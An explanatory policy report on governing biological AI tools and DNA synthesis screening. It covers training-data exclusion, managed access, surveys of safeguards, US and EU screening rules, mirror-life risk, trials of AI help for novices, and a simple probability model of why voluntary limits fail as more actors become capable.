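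Leaving viral data out of training measurably weakened two biological AI models on virus-related tasks. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2, a genome model, poorly estimated how well viruses that infect humans would function after a change to their genes. It also reports that ESM3, a protein model, performed noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left out viral proteins.

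Data exclusion suits open science unusually well because developers can let everyone download the model without vetting users or monitoring what they do. However, it also makes the model worse at legitimate work on human viruses, such as predicting which new variants will escape existing immunity. Researchers have also found that exclusion is partly reversible, so it is better at keeping a dangerous ability away from casual users than from determined experts.

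### Managed access and AlphaProteo

Managed access means giving a tool only to vetted users. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designs new proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target, which is useful for making drugs. The company has published a description of AlphaProteo but lets only selected researchers use the tool, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks that more than 30 governments and international organisations helped to guide. Vinicius Zambaldi, the first author of the AlphaProteo description, is one of the two Google DeepMind researchers who signed the 2024 commitments.

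Managed access lets a developer keep control over users, which it would lose if people could download the tool. It also leaves the tool's abilities intact, so an approved vaccine researcher gets the full benefit.

Some developers restrict access less tightly. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects between 10 and 20 examples of what developers say and do about misuse. One example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The repository reports that people could use it for free on a secure server after logging in, and that its developers had consulted more than 50 experts before releasing it. A login makes misuse easier to trace, but it is a much weaker check than choosing each user.

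With managed access, outsiders have to trust the company's choices because they cannot see whom it has refused or why. A company may also keep a tool private to protect its profits, so a closed tool is not necessarily a sign of restraint. One developer's caution also achieves less if others release similar tools. Baker's institute, which organised the 2024 commitments, lets anyone download its protein design tool, RFdiffusion3. This is consistent with the commitments, under which openness is the default and developers are expected to set limits only where they have found a serious risk that they cannot resolve.

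### Proposals for tiers and design-stage checks

Evo 2's developers decided for themselves which data to leave out of training, and other developers could still get that data from public databases. Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the most hazardous new data before any developer obtains it. They would sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from zero to four, with the vast majority at level zero and unrestricted. The levels rise with the danger of what a model could learn from the data, and level four covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous to people. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025.

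The restrictions would tighten with each level. At the lower levels, data providers might check users' identities and record what they download. For especially sensitive data, scientists would use a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their own software and can take out only results that have been checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. The proposal would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing could save lives.

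This is more precise than leaving out all viruses of a certain kind, and legitimate researchers would keep their access. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on the assumption that a model needs hazardous data to gain a hazardous ability. Some models already predict how viruses behave from genetic sequences alone, without the experimental results that the upper levels are meant to protect. If models become good at inferring dangerous facts from harmless data, the levels will need revising. The proposal also mainly concerns new data, because nobody can take back what is already public.

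Other proposals would check the design after someone has used an AI tool but before anyone orders DNA. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) summarises recommendations from the non-profit NTI. In 2024 NTI suggested that developers screen what users ask for and what the tool produces, and attach a digital signature to each design so that investigators could trace it. In 2026 it added a managed-access scheme in which the checks on users depend on how risky the tool is.

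Ali and colleagues say they know of no earlier working version of these checks, so they built a prototype. It examines plans for editing human genomes and allows, flags or refuses each one. In one test, a classifier detected 72% of harmless stand-ins for toxins and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary sequences. Because the sample was small, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 43% to 89%. The released software does not yet include that classifier. The prototype refused none of 288 legitimate plans, though all came from three templates.

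These results show that a design-stage check is possible, but not that one would stop a pandemic. The prototype leaves screening for pathogen sequences to DNA suppliers, and nobody has tested it against attack in everyday use. Such a check also works only if it is part of the system people use, and someone running a downloaded design tool on their own computer could leave it out.

### How many tools have safeguards

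Bengio and colleagues cite two studies of biological design tools. One found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. The other found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source.

*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, a survey by Villalobos and Atanasov at Epoch AI, covers more than 360 biological models, favouring recent ones that were large, capable or scientifically important. Fewer than 3% of the models, or about ten, had any of four kinds of safeguard: filtering the training data, evaluating risks, refusing dangerous requests and controlling access. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

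Epoch AI's later survey, which is about three times as large, found documented safeguards for a similar share of models, 3.2%, but this includes general-purpose models. Among specialised biological models, only 1.4%, or fewer than 20, had one. The researchers used AI to read the papers that introduced the models, then checked by hand every safeguard it reported. They are therefore unlikely to have credited a model with a safeguard it lacked, but they may have missed safeguards that the papers did not describe. The two surveys also defined safeguards differently, with the later one counting risk evaluations separately, so the figures do not show whether coverage has improved.

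The other two figures come from the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the researchers found 1,131 tools through a literature search, expert suggestions and targeted searches, then narrowed these to 367 that might be at the frontier of the field, and finally to 57. They scored each of the 57 on its potential for misuse and on its maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were rated red, the highest level of concern, and 15 amber. The 23% figure is therefore 13 of the 57 tools, and the 61.5% figure is eight of those 13.

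Eight openly available tools of high concern are a real problem, but the percentages are easy to misread. The researchers picked the 57 tools partly to cover different abilities that someone could misuse, so the 23% rated red does not describe biological design tools in general. Availability was also part of the score, so an open tool was more likely to be rated red than an equally capable closed one. The fact that 61.5% of the red tools are open is therefore not good evidence that developers are especially careless with their most dangerous tools.

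Many tools do not need safeguards, so the low rate of safeguards is also less alarming than it looks. Even among the 57 frontier tools, RAND and its partner thought that about half required no immediate action. The share of the 13 red tools with an effective safeguard would be much more informative than the share of all tools with any safeguard, but none of these percentages shows it. Bengio and colleagues add that many existing safeguards have had little thorough testing.

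### Why chatbot developers do more

Safeguards are much more common on the general-purpose models in the same surveys. Epoch AI found them on 95% of the leading ones, usually as filters that block dangerous requests or answers. Bengio and colleagues describe the policies behind these measures at three companies. OpenAI adds safeguards when a model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Anthropic has safety levels that depend partly on what a model could contribute to biological, chemical and other weapons, and Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels for similar risks. All three, among other developers, strengthened their safeguards in 2025, although OpenAI and Anthropic said they had no definitive evidence that their models had crossed the relevant thresholds.

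These policies focus on weapons and severe harm, so they may have the same gap as the Biological Weapons Convention, which allows work for peaceful purposes. A company that wanted to refuse all help with mirror organisms would need a rule that covers the organisms themselves, whatever the user's purpose.

The gap in safeguards between chatbots and specialised tools probably has more to do with who develops them than with how much the developers care. A few wealthy companies build the leading chatbots and can afford teams to test them. Universities build most specialised tools, often with small grants and no biosecurity staff. Zakaria counts developers in 76 countries. Halstead argues that self-regulation is less likely to succeed among so many scattered groups. Governments have considered limits based on computing power for chatbots, but Halstead argues that such limits may miss the risky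 biological tools.

Restraint is easier in this field because the developers of a few widely used models could influence many others when they decide what data to include and how to release their models. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey are adaptations of an existing model, and 58 build on a single family of protein models called ESM-2. But these decisions can limit only future models, since thousands of researchers already have the current ones.

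RAND is also developing a public observatory that will track new tools and give developers a calculator for assessing their own. A small laboratory could use the calculator without hiring a specialist. Its usefulness would still depend on developers answering honestly and acting on the result, and RAND says it will not serve as a safety certificate.

### The case for openness

The signatories of the 2024 commitments call openness a core scientific value and warn against exaggerating risks as an excuse to limit it. Openness lets scientists repeat one another's work, find its errors and build on it. Baker's field grew quickly partly because laboratories shared their software. Outsiders can also examine an open tool for dangers its developer missed, whereas the public has to rely on a company's assurances about a closed one.

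Openness matters especially to scientists in poorer countries. A researcher who can download a tool does not need an expensive licence or a personal connection to its developer. If developers approved users one by one, they might favour well-known universities and turn away capable laboratories they had never heard of. The signatories promise to include more of the world in their research, but none of the 186 gives an African affiliation. The list of supporters includes at least four people from African health organisations, but being a supporter gives them no formal part in deciding what developers release.

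The main reply to the case for open release is that it is irreversible. Zakaria points out that nobody can recall or effectively restrict a tool once it is open, so a developer who underestimates a danger cannot correct the mistake. Outside scrutiny helps much less if it finds the problem after release. Poorer countries would also suffer badly in a pandemic, and many have weaker health systems, so they have an interest in preventing one as well as in equal access to tools.

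The two sides partly agree. Bloomfield and colleagues also want most biological data to stay open, and they argue that controlling the most hazardous data would make it safer to release models freely. The signatories accept that developers should restrict a tool with serious unresolved risks. It is harder to settle who should decide which tools have such risks. For now the developer usually decides, since it knows the tool best, but it also gains the most from releasing it.

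The field is also less open than people sometimes assume. Bengio and colleagues write that most biological AI tools have open weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. In Epoch AI's later survey, developers had released the weights of only about 23% of models, though 58% came with the code to run them. The surveys cover different sets of tools, so both may be accurate. But if Epoch AI's figure is closer to the truth, developers have more opportunity to limit future releases than the usual description implies.

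### Carrying on carefully

The protein designers wrote in their commitments that the benefits of current AI tools "far outweigh the potential for harm", and they promised to carry on with care. The scientists who issued the mirror-life warning saw too little benefit to justify going ahead at all. George Church and the biophysicist Petra Schwille signed both documents. They could consistently sign both because protein design already produces vaccines and medicines.

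The protein designers who signed the commitments promised to be careful and did not have to abandon any project, whereas several of the mirror-life scientists gave up a long-held ambition when they promised to stop. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how the protein designers would behave if restraint required a large sacrifice, for example if a test revealed a danger in a tool that a company was about to sell.

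The promise to test software before releasing it, and to limit its release if necessary, comes closest to the checkpoints that Evans and colleagues proposed for mirror biology. But other scientists and the public would help weigh the risks at those checkpoints. Under the 2024 commitments, developers should communicate the risks they find, but each developer judges whether its own tool is safe enough to release.

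In 2025, researchers used a biological AI model to generate the complete genome of a working virus, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the first AI design on that scale. Brian Hie of Stanford University, who signed the 2024 commitments, took part. The virus infects bacteria, not people. Choosing such a virus is the sort of precaution the commitments encourage, but the work still showed that AI can design a whole viral genome. A firebreak like the one the RAND scientist wants for mirror life might have ruled out the experiment.

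The commitments predate the mirror-life warning, and the version with the April 2025 list of signatories still did not mention mirror organisms. A signatory who accepts the warning would presumably regard work towards a mirror bacterium as likely to cause overall harm, but one who thinks the danger is exaggerated could disagree without breaking the commitments. The signatories have promised to revise the commitments as needed. They could add a sentence against designing mirror organisms, which would place almost no limits on their own research.

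## DNA synthesis screening, from industry pledge to calls for law

The protein designers' promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders is useful only if enough suppliers screen their orders. Some companies began screening voluntarily in the 2000s. In June 2026, leaders of several of these companies, including the chair of the industry's screening consortium, asked Congress to require screening.

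### Why a design needs a supplier

Most laboratories order the DNA for a computer-designed sequence from a specialist company. Delivery takes days, Representative Brian Babin told the House in a debate published in the Congressional Record as *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026). (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.) Some laboratories make their own DNA with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser, so screening rules often cover the manufacturers of these machines too.

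Suppliers compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they confirm who the customer is and whether that customer has a legitimate use for the material. They need both checks because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. The US health department's guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises, also recommends that suppliers and customers keep records of transfers of hazardous sequences.

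A supplier can make these checks no matter which AI model, if any, produced the design. This is a great advantage because many design tools are free to download, but most of their users still have to order DNA. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI-designed sequences had exposed a weakness in screening software, which suppliers then worked to repair.

### The industry's own rules

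After scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse, ahead of governments, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey's *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). By the mid-2000s, these organisations had developed screening software that suppliers could choose to use.

In 2009 a group of DNA suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members follow a shared protocol for screening orders and customers and keeping records. The consortium says its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

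That figure measures capacity, so a few large members could account for most of it even if many small companies had not joined. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund that works on pandemic risks, counts companies instead. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal for more than 80% of providers of synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They presumably think the present share is lower.

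The fund also wants public information about screening to be vague enough that a malicious customer cannot easily tell which suppliers are lax. This is sensible, but it removes one of the main pressures behind a voluntary limit, because customers and journalists cannot shame a careless company that security experts would rather not name. An official inspector could test suppliers in private and penalise those that failed.

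The US government at first only recommended screening. In April 2024, the White House issued a framework that required recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screen (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). On 5 May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to revise or replace it. That July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that "policy whiplash" between administrations could weaken suppliers' incentive to invest in screening, and said it wanted Congress to write the requirement into law. The replacement did not appear for another 16 months.

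### The cost of being careful

A supplier that screens its orders pays for software and for staff who review suspicious ones and question customers, and it may deliver late or lose a sale. Competitors that skip screening avoid all this and can charge less. Most customers want harmless DNA quickly and cheaply, and screening gives them only the slightly lower risk that everyone shares. As DNA gets cheaper, the cost of checking an order may become a larger share of its price.

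The White House has acknowledged that responsible companies have had to compete with companies that skip safeguards. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* cites this statement from the preamble to the policy that replaced the 2024 framework. The European Commission makes a similar complaint in its proposed Biotech Act, available on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments share documents. It says that differing or absent national rules raise costs and leave companies competing on unequal terms.

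A DNA supplier that already screens orders has less to fear from a legal duty to screen, because the duty would mostly add to the costs of rivals that don't. This helps to explain why suppliers want a law, while many biologists at Asilomar in 1975 were trying to avoid one.

### The open letter of June 2026

The letter appeared late on 3 June, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that two American think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised it. It had 69 signatories that week, according to a newsletter from the US biotechnology commission (NSCEB, 2026), and more have signed since.

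*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) asks Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to check orders and verify customers. Its signatories also want suppliers to keep records of what they make, so that investigators could trace a dangerous sequence back to its source if the first check missed it. They expect that knowing a sequence could be traced would deter some people. They want Congress to act "this session" and suggest that states consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

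As part of their case, they write that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities, and that the knowledge barrier to obtaining biological weapons may "meaningfully erode". They concede that the evidence about the present threat is "genuinely mixed", but argue that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. Their reasons are that scientists and governments have recognised the danger for decades and that screening disrupts research less than most precautions.

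The list of signatories supports that last claim. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed, but so did Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of exaggerated claims about AI. David Baker, whose institute organised the protein designers' commitments, also signed, as did Kevin Esvelt, David Relman and John Glass, who all helped produce the mirror-life warning.

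The AI executives' support is the least surprising, because the law would mainly regulate another industry and checks by DNA suppliers could ease the pressure for tighter limits on AI models. The suppliers' support means more because the law would apply to them. Emily Leproust, chief executive of Twist Bioscience, and James Diggans, a Twist vice president who chairs the consortium's board, both signed. Diggans knows the voluntary system well and still thinks a law is necessary. Twist may gain from a law that raises its rivals' costs, but this would also correct the unfairness the suppliers complain about.

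### What Congress has done since

Congress already had a bill that would do much of what the signatories wanted. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines, with audits and unannounced tests. Courts could fine companies up to $750,000 and individuals up to $500,000 for breaking the rules.

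Three weeks after the letter, Senator Ossoff (2026) cited it when he wrote to the White House science office about AI and the trade in synthetic DNA. Then, on 20 July, the House passed a different bill, H.R. 3029, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) help develop better technical standards for screening, though suppliers would not have to follow them. Babin told the House that the bill "does not create a new regulatory regime", and the House Science Committee praised it for avoiding "new federal mandates" in *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. The bill reached the Senate on 21 July, according to BillTrack50.

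The House bill could still make a later law more effective, because requiring suppliers to screen does little good if nobody can measure whether the screening works. But the bill does not solve the competitive problem, since a supplier could ignore the standards and keep its lower costs. It also dates from April 2025, so its passage does not show that the signatories persuaded anyone.

On 31 August members of the House introduced H.R. 10197, a bill on the security of DNA synthesis, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. In November NTI was urging the sponsors of this bill and the Senate bill to combine them and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced, and even popular bills often fail for lack of time. Hardly anyone in public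 life opposes screening itself, but people disagree about whether the law should require it. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* cites support for screening in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and from both parties in Congress.

### What is binding in December 2026

No federal law requires every American DNA supplier to screen. The White House issued its replacement for the 2024 framework on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. Like the framework, it places conditions on recipients of federal life-sciences money, who will have to buy DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. It takes effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027.

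Under the new policy, NIST will set standards and test suppliers' screening systems, whereas the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the breach can count against the whole institution.

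王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who signed the June letter, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But Endy doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funds. H.R. 3029 would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's research on screening, but only out of money Congress has already authorised for the agency.

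Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. Esvelt hopes the policy will lead suppliers to screen every customer. That could happen, since one system for all orders may be simpler than two, and institutions that received no federal money once adopted American rules on genetic engineering. But a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to follow the policy. A later president could also change it without asking Congress, as Trump did with the last one.

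Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since October 2024, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reported in January that the government had said it would consider making screening mandatory. The European Union's proposed duty to screen is part of the Biotech Act, which the Commission put forward in December 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still described the act as a legislative proposal in April. Health ministers first debated it on 16 June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, and there is no sign that it has since become law.

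### Objections to a universal duty

Some objections concern cost. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) replied in February that many leading American biotechnology companies already meet standards like those in the Senate bill. This is a good answer for those companies but not for a small supplier that has never screened. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends expanding the American industry of independent screening companies, which would let a small supplier buy the service instead of building its own. It also warns of regulatory capture, in which the companies a law is meant to control gain too much influence over it. Large suppliers know most about screening, so regulators will need their advice, but these suppliers could favour rules that suit their own systems and keep new competitors out.

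Laboratories would face delays and paperwork too. Esvelt expects the November policy to give university biosafety officers much more work. Under the Senate bill, suppliers could offer faster review to institutions with a good record, and regulators would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. Because most orders are harmless, these provisions should spare most university scientists much trouble. They would do less for a new company or community laboratory with a legitimate use for a sensitive sequence but no record. Monrad and colleagues list cheap and easy access for legitimate customers as a goal, so regulators could treat long delays for small laboratories as a failure of the system.

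Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raises another objection, that American rules stop at the border. The Senate bill partly addresses this by covering anyone who sells synthetic DNA to buyers in the United States, wherever the seller is. Hopkins argues that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep their American customers, which could spread the practice without a treaty. This is plausible for companies that depend on those customers, but the bill would not affect a supplier that sells only elsewhere, and an American court might struggle to collect damages from a company with no property in the country. A European law with the same requirement would help by adding a second large market.

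Gronvall also thinks screening is only one of many tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Those measures would also help in a natural pandemic, but they limit damage after an outbreak begins, whereas screening might prevent one.

### Purchases of mirror materials

The scientists who issued the 2024 mirror-life warning suggested that governments consider monitoring purchases of the ingredients of mirror DNA and RNA. Unlike a pledge, monitoring would apply even to people who never agreed to the limit. It could also help reveal secret or mislabelled work, because investigators could examine purchase records years before anyone could make an organism.

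Suppliers ordinarily screen orders for sequences from known pathogens. The check for mirror-image ingredients would have to differ, because chemists who develop mirror drugs buy the same ingredients that someone working towards a mirror organism would need. Suppliers would have to pay more attention to who was buying, how much and for what purpose. That should be manageable while the market is small and specialised, but it will get harder if mirror drugs succeed and many more laboratories place orders.

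The competitive problem would also be smaller, at least for now. Few companies probably depend on selling mirror DNA, so a rule adopted soon would cost them little, and no careless supplier has yet built a business on avoiding it. Ordinary DNA suppliers had been screening voluntarily for well over a decade before the US government set conditions on purchases by the customers it funds, and by then careful suppliers were competing with careless ones.

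Suppliers would still need scientists to tell them what to refuse. They could turn away a customer who openly wanted to build a mirror organism, but they lack the expertise to settle the dispute over mirror ribosomes. Until scientists settle it, suppliers could record purchases for mirror-ribosome research without blocking them. Ting Zhu's laboratory could then continue its work, and regulators could see how many others were doing similar research.

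## Whether voluntary limits last when AI makes the work cheaper and harm is irreversible

Purchase records for mirror materials would help regulators count the laboratories able to work towards a mirror organism. AI could increase that number by making the work cheaper or by supplying skills a laboratory lacks. There is dispute over how much it has already done so, and the answer differs between mirror biology and other AI-enabled biodesign.

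### AI and the price of a mirror organism

There is little sign that AI has yet brought a mirror organism much closer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that experts think progress in AI may overcome some of the obstacles to making mirror molecules and more complex mirror components. According to the same review, participants at the National Academies workshop suggested that AI could help design more stable medicines from mirror-image amino acids, or simpler molecular systems that are easier to make. But they noted that current models are poor at predicting how mirror components behave because there is so little data to train them on.

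That shortage may not last. Chemists add to the data whenever they make and test a mirror molecule, and hardly anyone wants to stop them from making mirror molecules for medicines. The Congressional Research Service says AI may lower the technical hurdles to mirror life by improving the tools for designing DNA, RNA and genomes. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board thinks the cost could fall too, but the summary of its brief attributes this to continued scientific progress and does not mention AI.

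The barrier to making mirror bacteria is still very high. Cuéllar and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with some help from AI, might produce them sooner than the ten years or more that scientists expect. That is 125 to 250 times the $4 million that the University of California San Diego announced for its mirror-cell project in 2019. Governments, large companies and a few very rich people could afford it, but they would also have to recruit specialists, many of whom now think nobody should do the work.

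Cuéllar and colleagues do not estimate how much AI might reduce the cost. If it fell to a tenth, it would be $50 million to $100 million. Preventive, the start-up that wants to edit human embryos, raised $30 million from private investors, so a company with a controversial aim can already raise money on nearly that scale.

AI-enabled biodesign is already much cheaper. Many design tools are free to download, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis that found almost as many new tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. How much this matters depends on whether AI also helps people with laboratory work.

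### Trials of AI help for beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have either internet access alone or internet access plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks, with no instruction in how to do them. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

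Only nine people finished, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. Its main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Other measures slightly favoured the group with AI. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in that group succeeded. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

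Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners who had AI models with beginners who had only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting all the help the models could give.

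Earlier trials were smaller and mostly inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, which found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit, and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts, which found no significant benefit. Of two laboratory studies in 2025, one with eight participants found no evidence of a benefit, and one with ten found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to confirm it. A later controlled trial compared performance with and without two Claude models and reported ratios of 2.53 and 1.70.

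The trials' estimates seem to rise over time, as one would expect if better models give more help. But the trials also differ in their tasks, participants and scoring, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing the estimates directly.

One of the newest trials can't add to the trend because everyone in it used AI, so it can't show how much the AI helped. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a test in which ten beginners used a new model called Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each had five hours to write a plan. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant and came from three people, since nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. Such a test can help a developer decide whether its model adds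 to the danger from models already available.

### Whether laboratory skill is still the bottleneck

Many biologists attribute the gap between the computer trials and the laboratory trial to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. On this view, better chatbots will add little danger, because they improve the advice, while a beginner's main difficulty is carrying it out. The result from Hong and colleagues fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the models of mid-2025 often gave bad advice.

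Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the trial's records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at a task that began with planning on a computer and ended with work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting a key planning choice right, but the participants' laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate in the work by hand may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The researchers also found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

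This is good evidence that lack of skill was not the only obstacle, though it covers only one task, and some of the people with a bad plan might have failed in the laboratory anyway. It makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a current model. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which deserves some weight but is weaker evidence than a trial. SecureBio staff wrote that article and contributed to Zhang's study, so much of the evidence against the skill barrier comes from one organisation.

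Automation may also reduce the need for people with laboratory skills. In November 2026 scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) notes that people still built the laboratory, prepared its materials, restocked it and fixed some of its failures. The person making the request needs less expertise, but somebody else has to supply it. Whoever runs such a laboratory could therefore refuse a dangerous request, much as a DNA supplier can refuse an order.

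Even a large improvement in beginners' skills would raise the danger by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future version of the 2025 trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. An attack also requires materials, money and a wish to do harm, and most people have no such wish.

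Trials with beginners are also weak evidence about mirror organisms, which no beginner could make. The relevant actor is a well-funded group of experts, and the main question is whether AI would let a small group do work that now needs a large one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that well-resourced groups may gain relatively less from AI because they are already capable, but that even a modest gain by such groups could matter more.

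### The chance of at least one breach

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of capable actors matters so much. Suppose that *n* actors are able to do the work, and that each has the same chance *p* of breaching the limit in any one year, whatever the others do. The chance that one actor keeps to the limit for a year is 1 − *p*. For all of them to keep to it for *T* years, this has to happen *nT* times in a row, so the chance of at least one breach is

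1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*)

The following figures are illustrations for a period of 20 years, not estimates for any real field.

| Capable actors | Yearly chance of a breach by each: 0.1% | Yearly chance of a breach by each: 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 86% | 18% |
| 1,000 | More than 99% | 86% |

If ten actors each have a 0.1% chance of breaching a voluntary limit in any year, the limit has about an 18% chance of failing within 20 years. With 100 such actors, it will probably fail in that time, and each would have to become ten times less likely to breach it to bring the chance back to 18%. The chance of a breach would reach one half after about 69 years with ten actors, but after only about seven years with 100. If AI makes the work cheaper and more people become able to do it, a voluntary limit can therefore fail even if nobody becomes less responsible.

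Nobody knows the value of *p*. Michael Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that even estimates of the risk of accidents with pandemic pathogens have wide margins of error, partly because nobody can know whether laboratories reported every accident. Several of the formula's assumptions are also false in ways that matter.

The 86% figure assumes that the actors decide independently. But scientists read the same journals, depend on the same funders and care about one another's opinion, so they tend to comply or defect together. If 100 actors behaved exactly alike, they would count as one, and the chance of a breach over 20 years would be 2%. Strong shared norms work partly by making scientists act alike, and real communities probably fall somewhere between these two extremes. However, an event such as a war, or a rumour that a rival country has started a secret programme, can also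 raise *p* for every actor at once.

The actors also differ. Suppose 99 of the 100 each have a 0.001% chance of causing a breach in any year, and the last has a 2% chance. The chance of at least one breach over 20 years is about 35%, but it would be 2% without the last actor. Further pledges from the careful 99 would barely reduce the risk. This is a serious weakness of voluntary limits, because the people easiest to persuade are usually those who were least likely to cause a breach.

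Detecting attempts early can compensate for a growing number of actors. The formula treats a breach as instantaneous, but making a mirror organism would take years, during which somebody might notice and stop the work. If monitors stopped nine in ten attempts before completion, that would have the same effect as cutting *p* tenfold. But a long project does not guarantee that anyone will intervene. He Jiankui's project lasted 29 months before it became public, and the people who knew of it did not stop it. AI might also leave less time to intervene by speeding up the work.

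Finally, *n*, the number of capable actors, changes over time. It is zero for mirror organisms today, so nobody can yet break the limit. If *n* later rose steadily from ten to 100 over 20 years, with *p* at 0.1%, the chance of a breach would be about 67%. Most of the danger would come in the later years, so a limit could go unbroken for a decade and still be likely to fail in the next.

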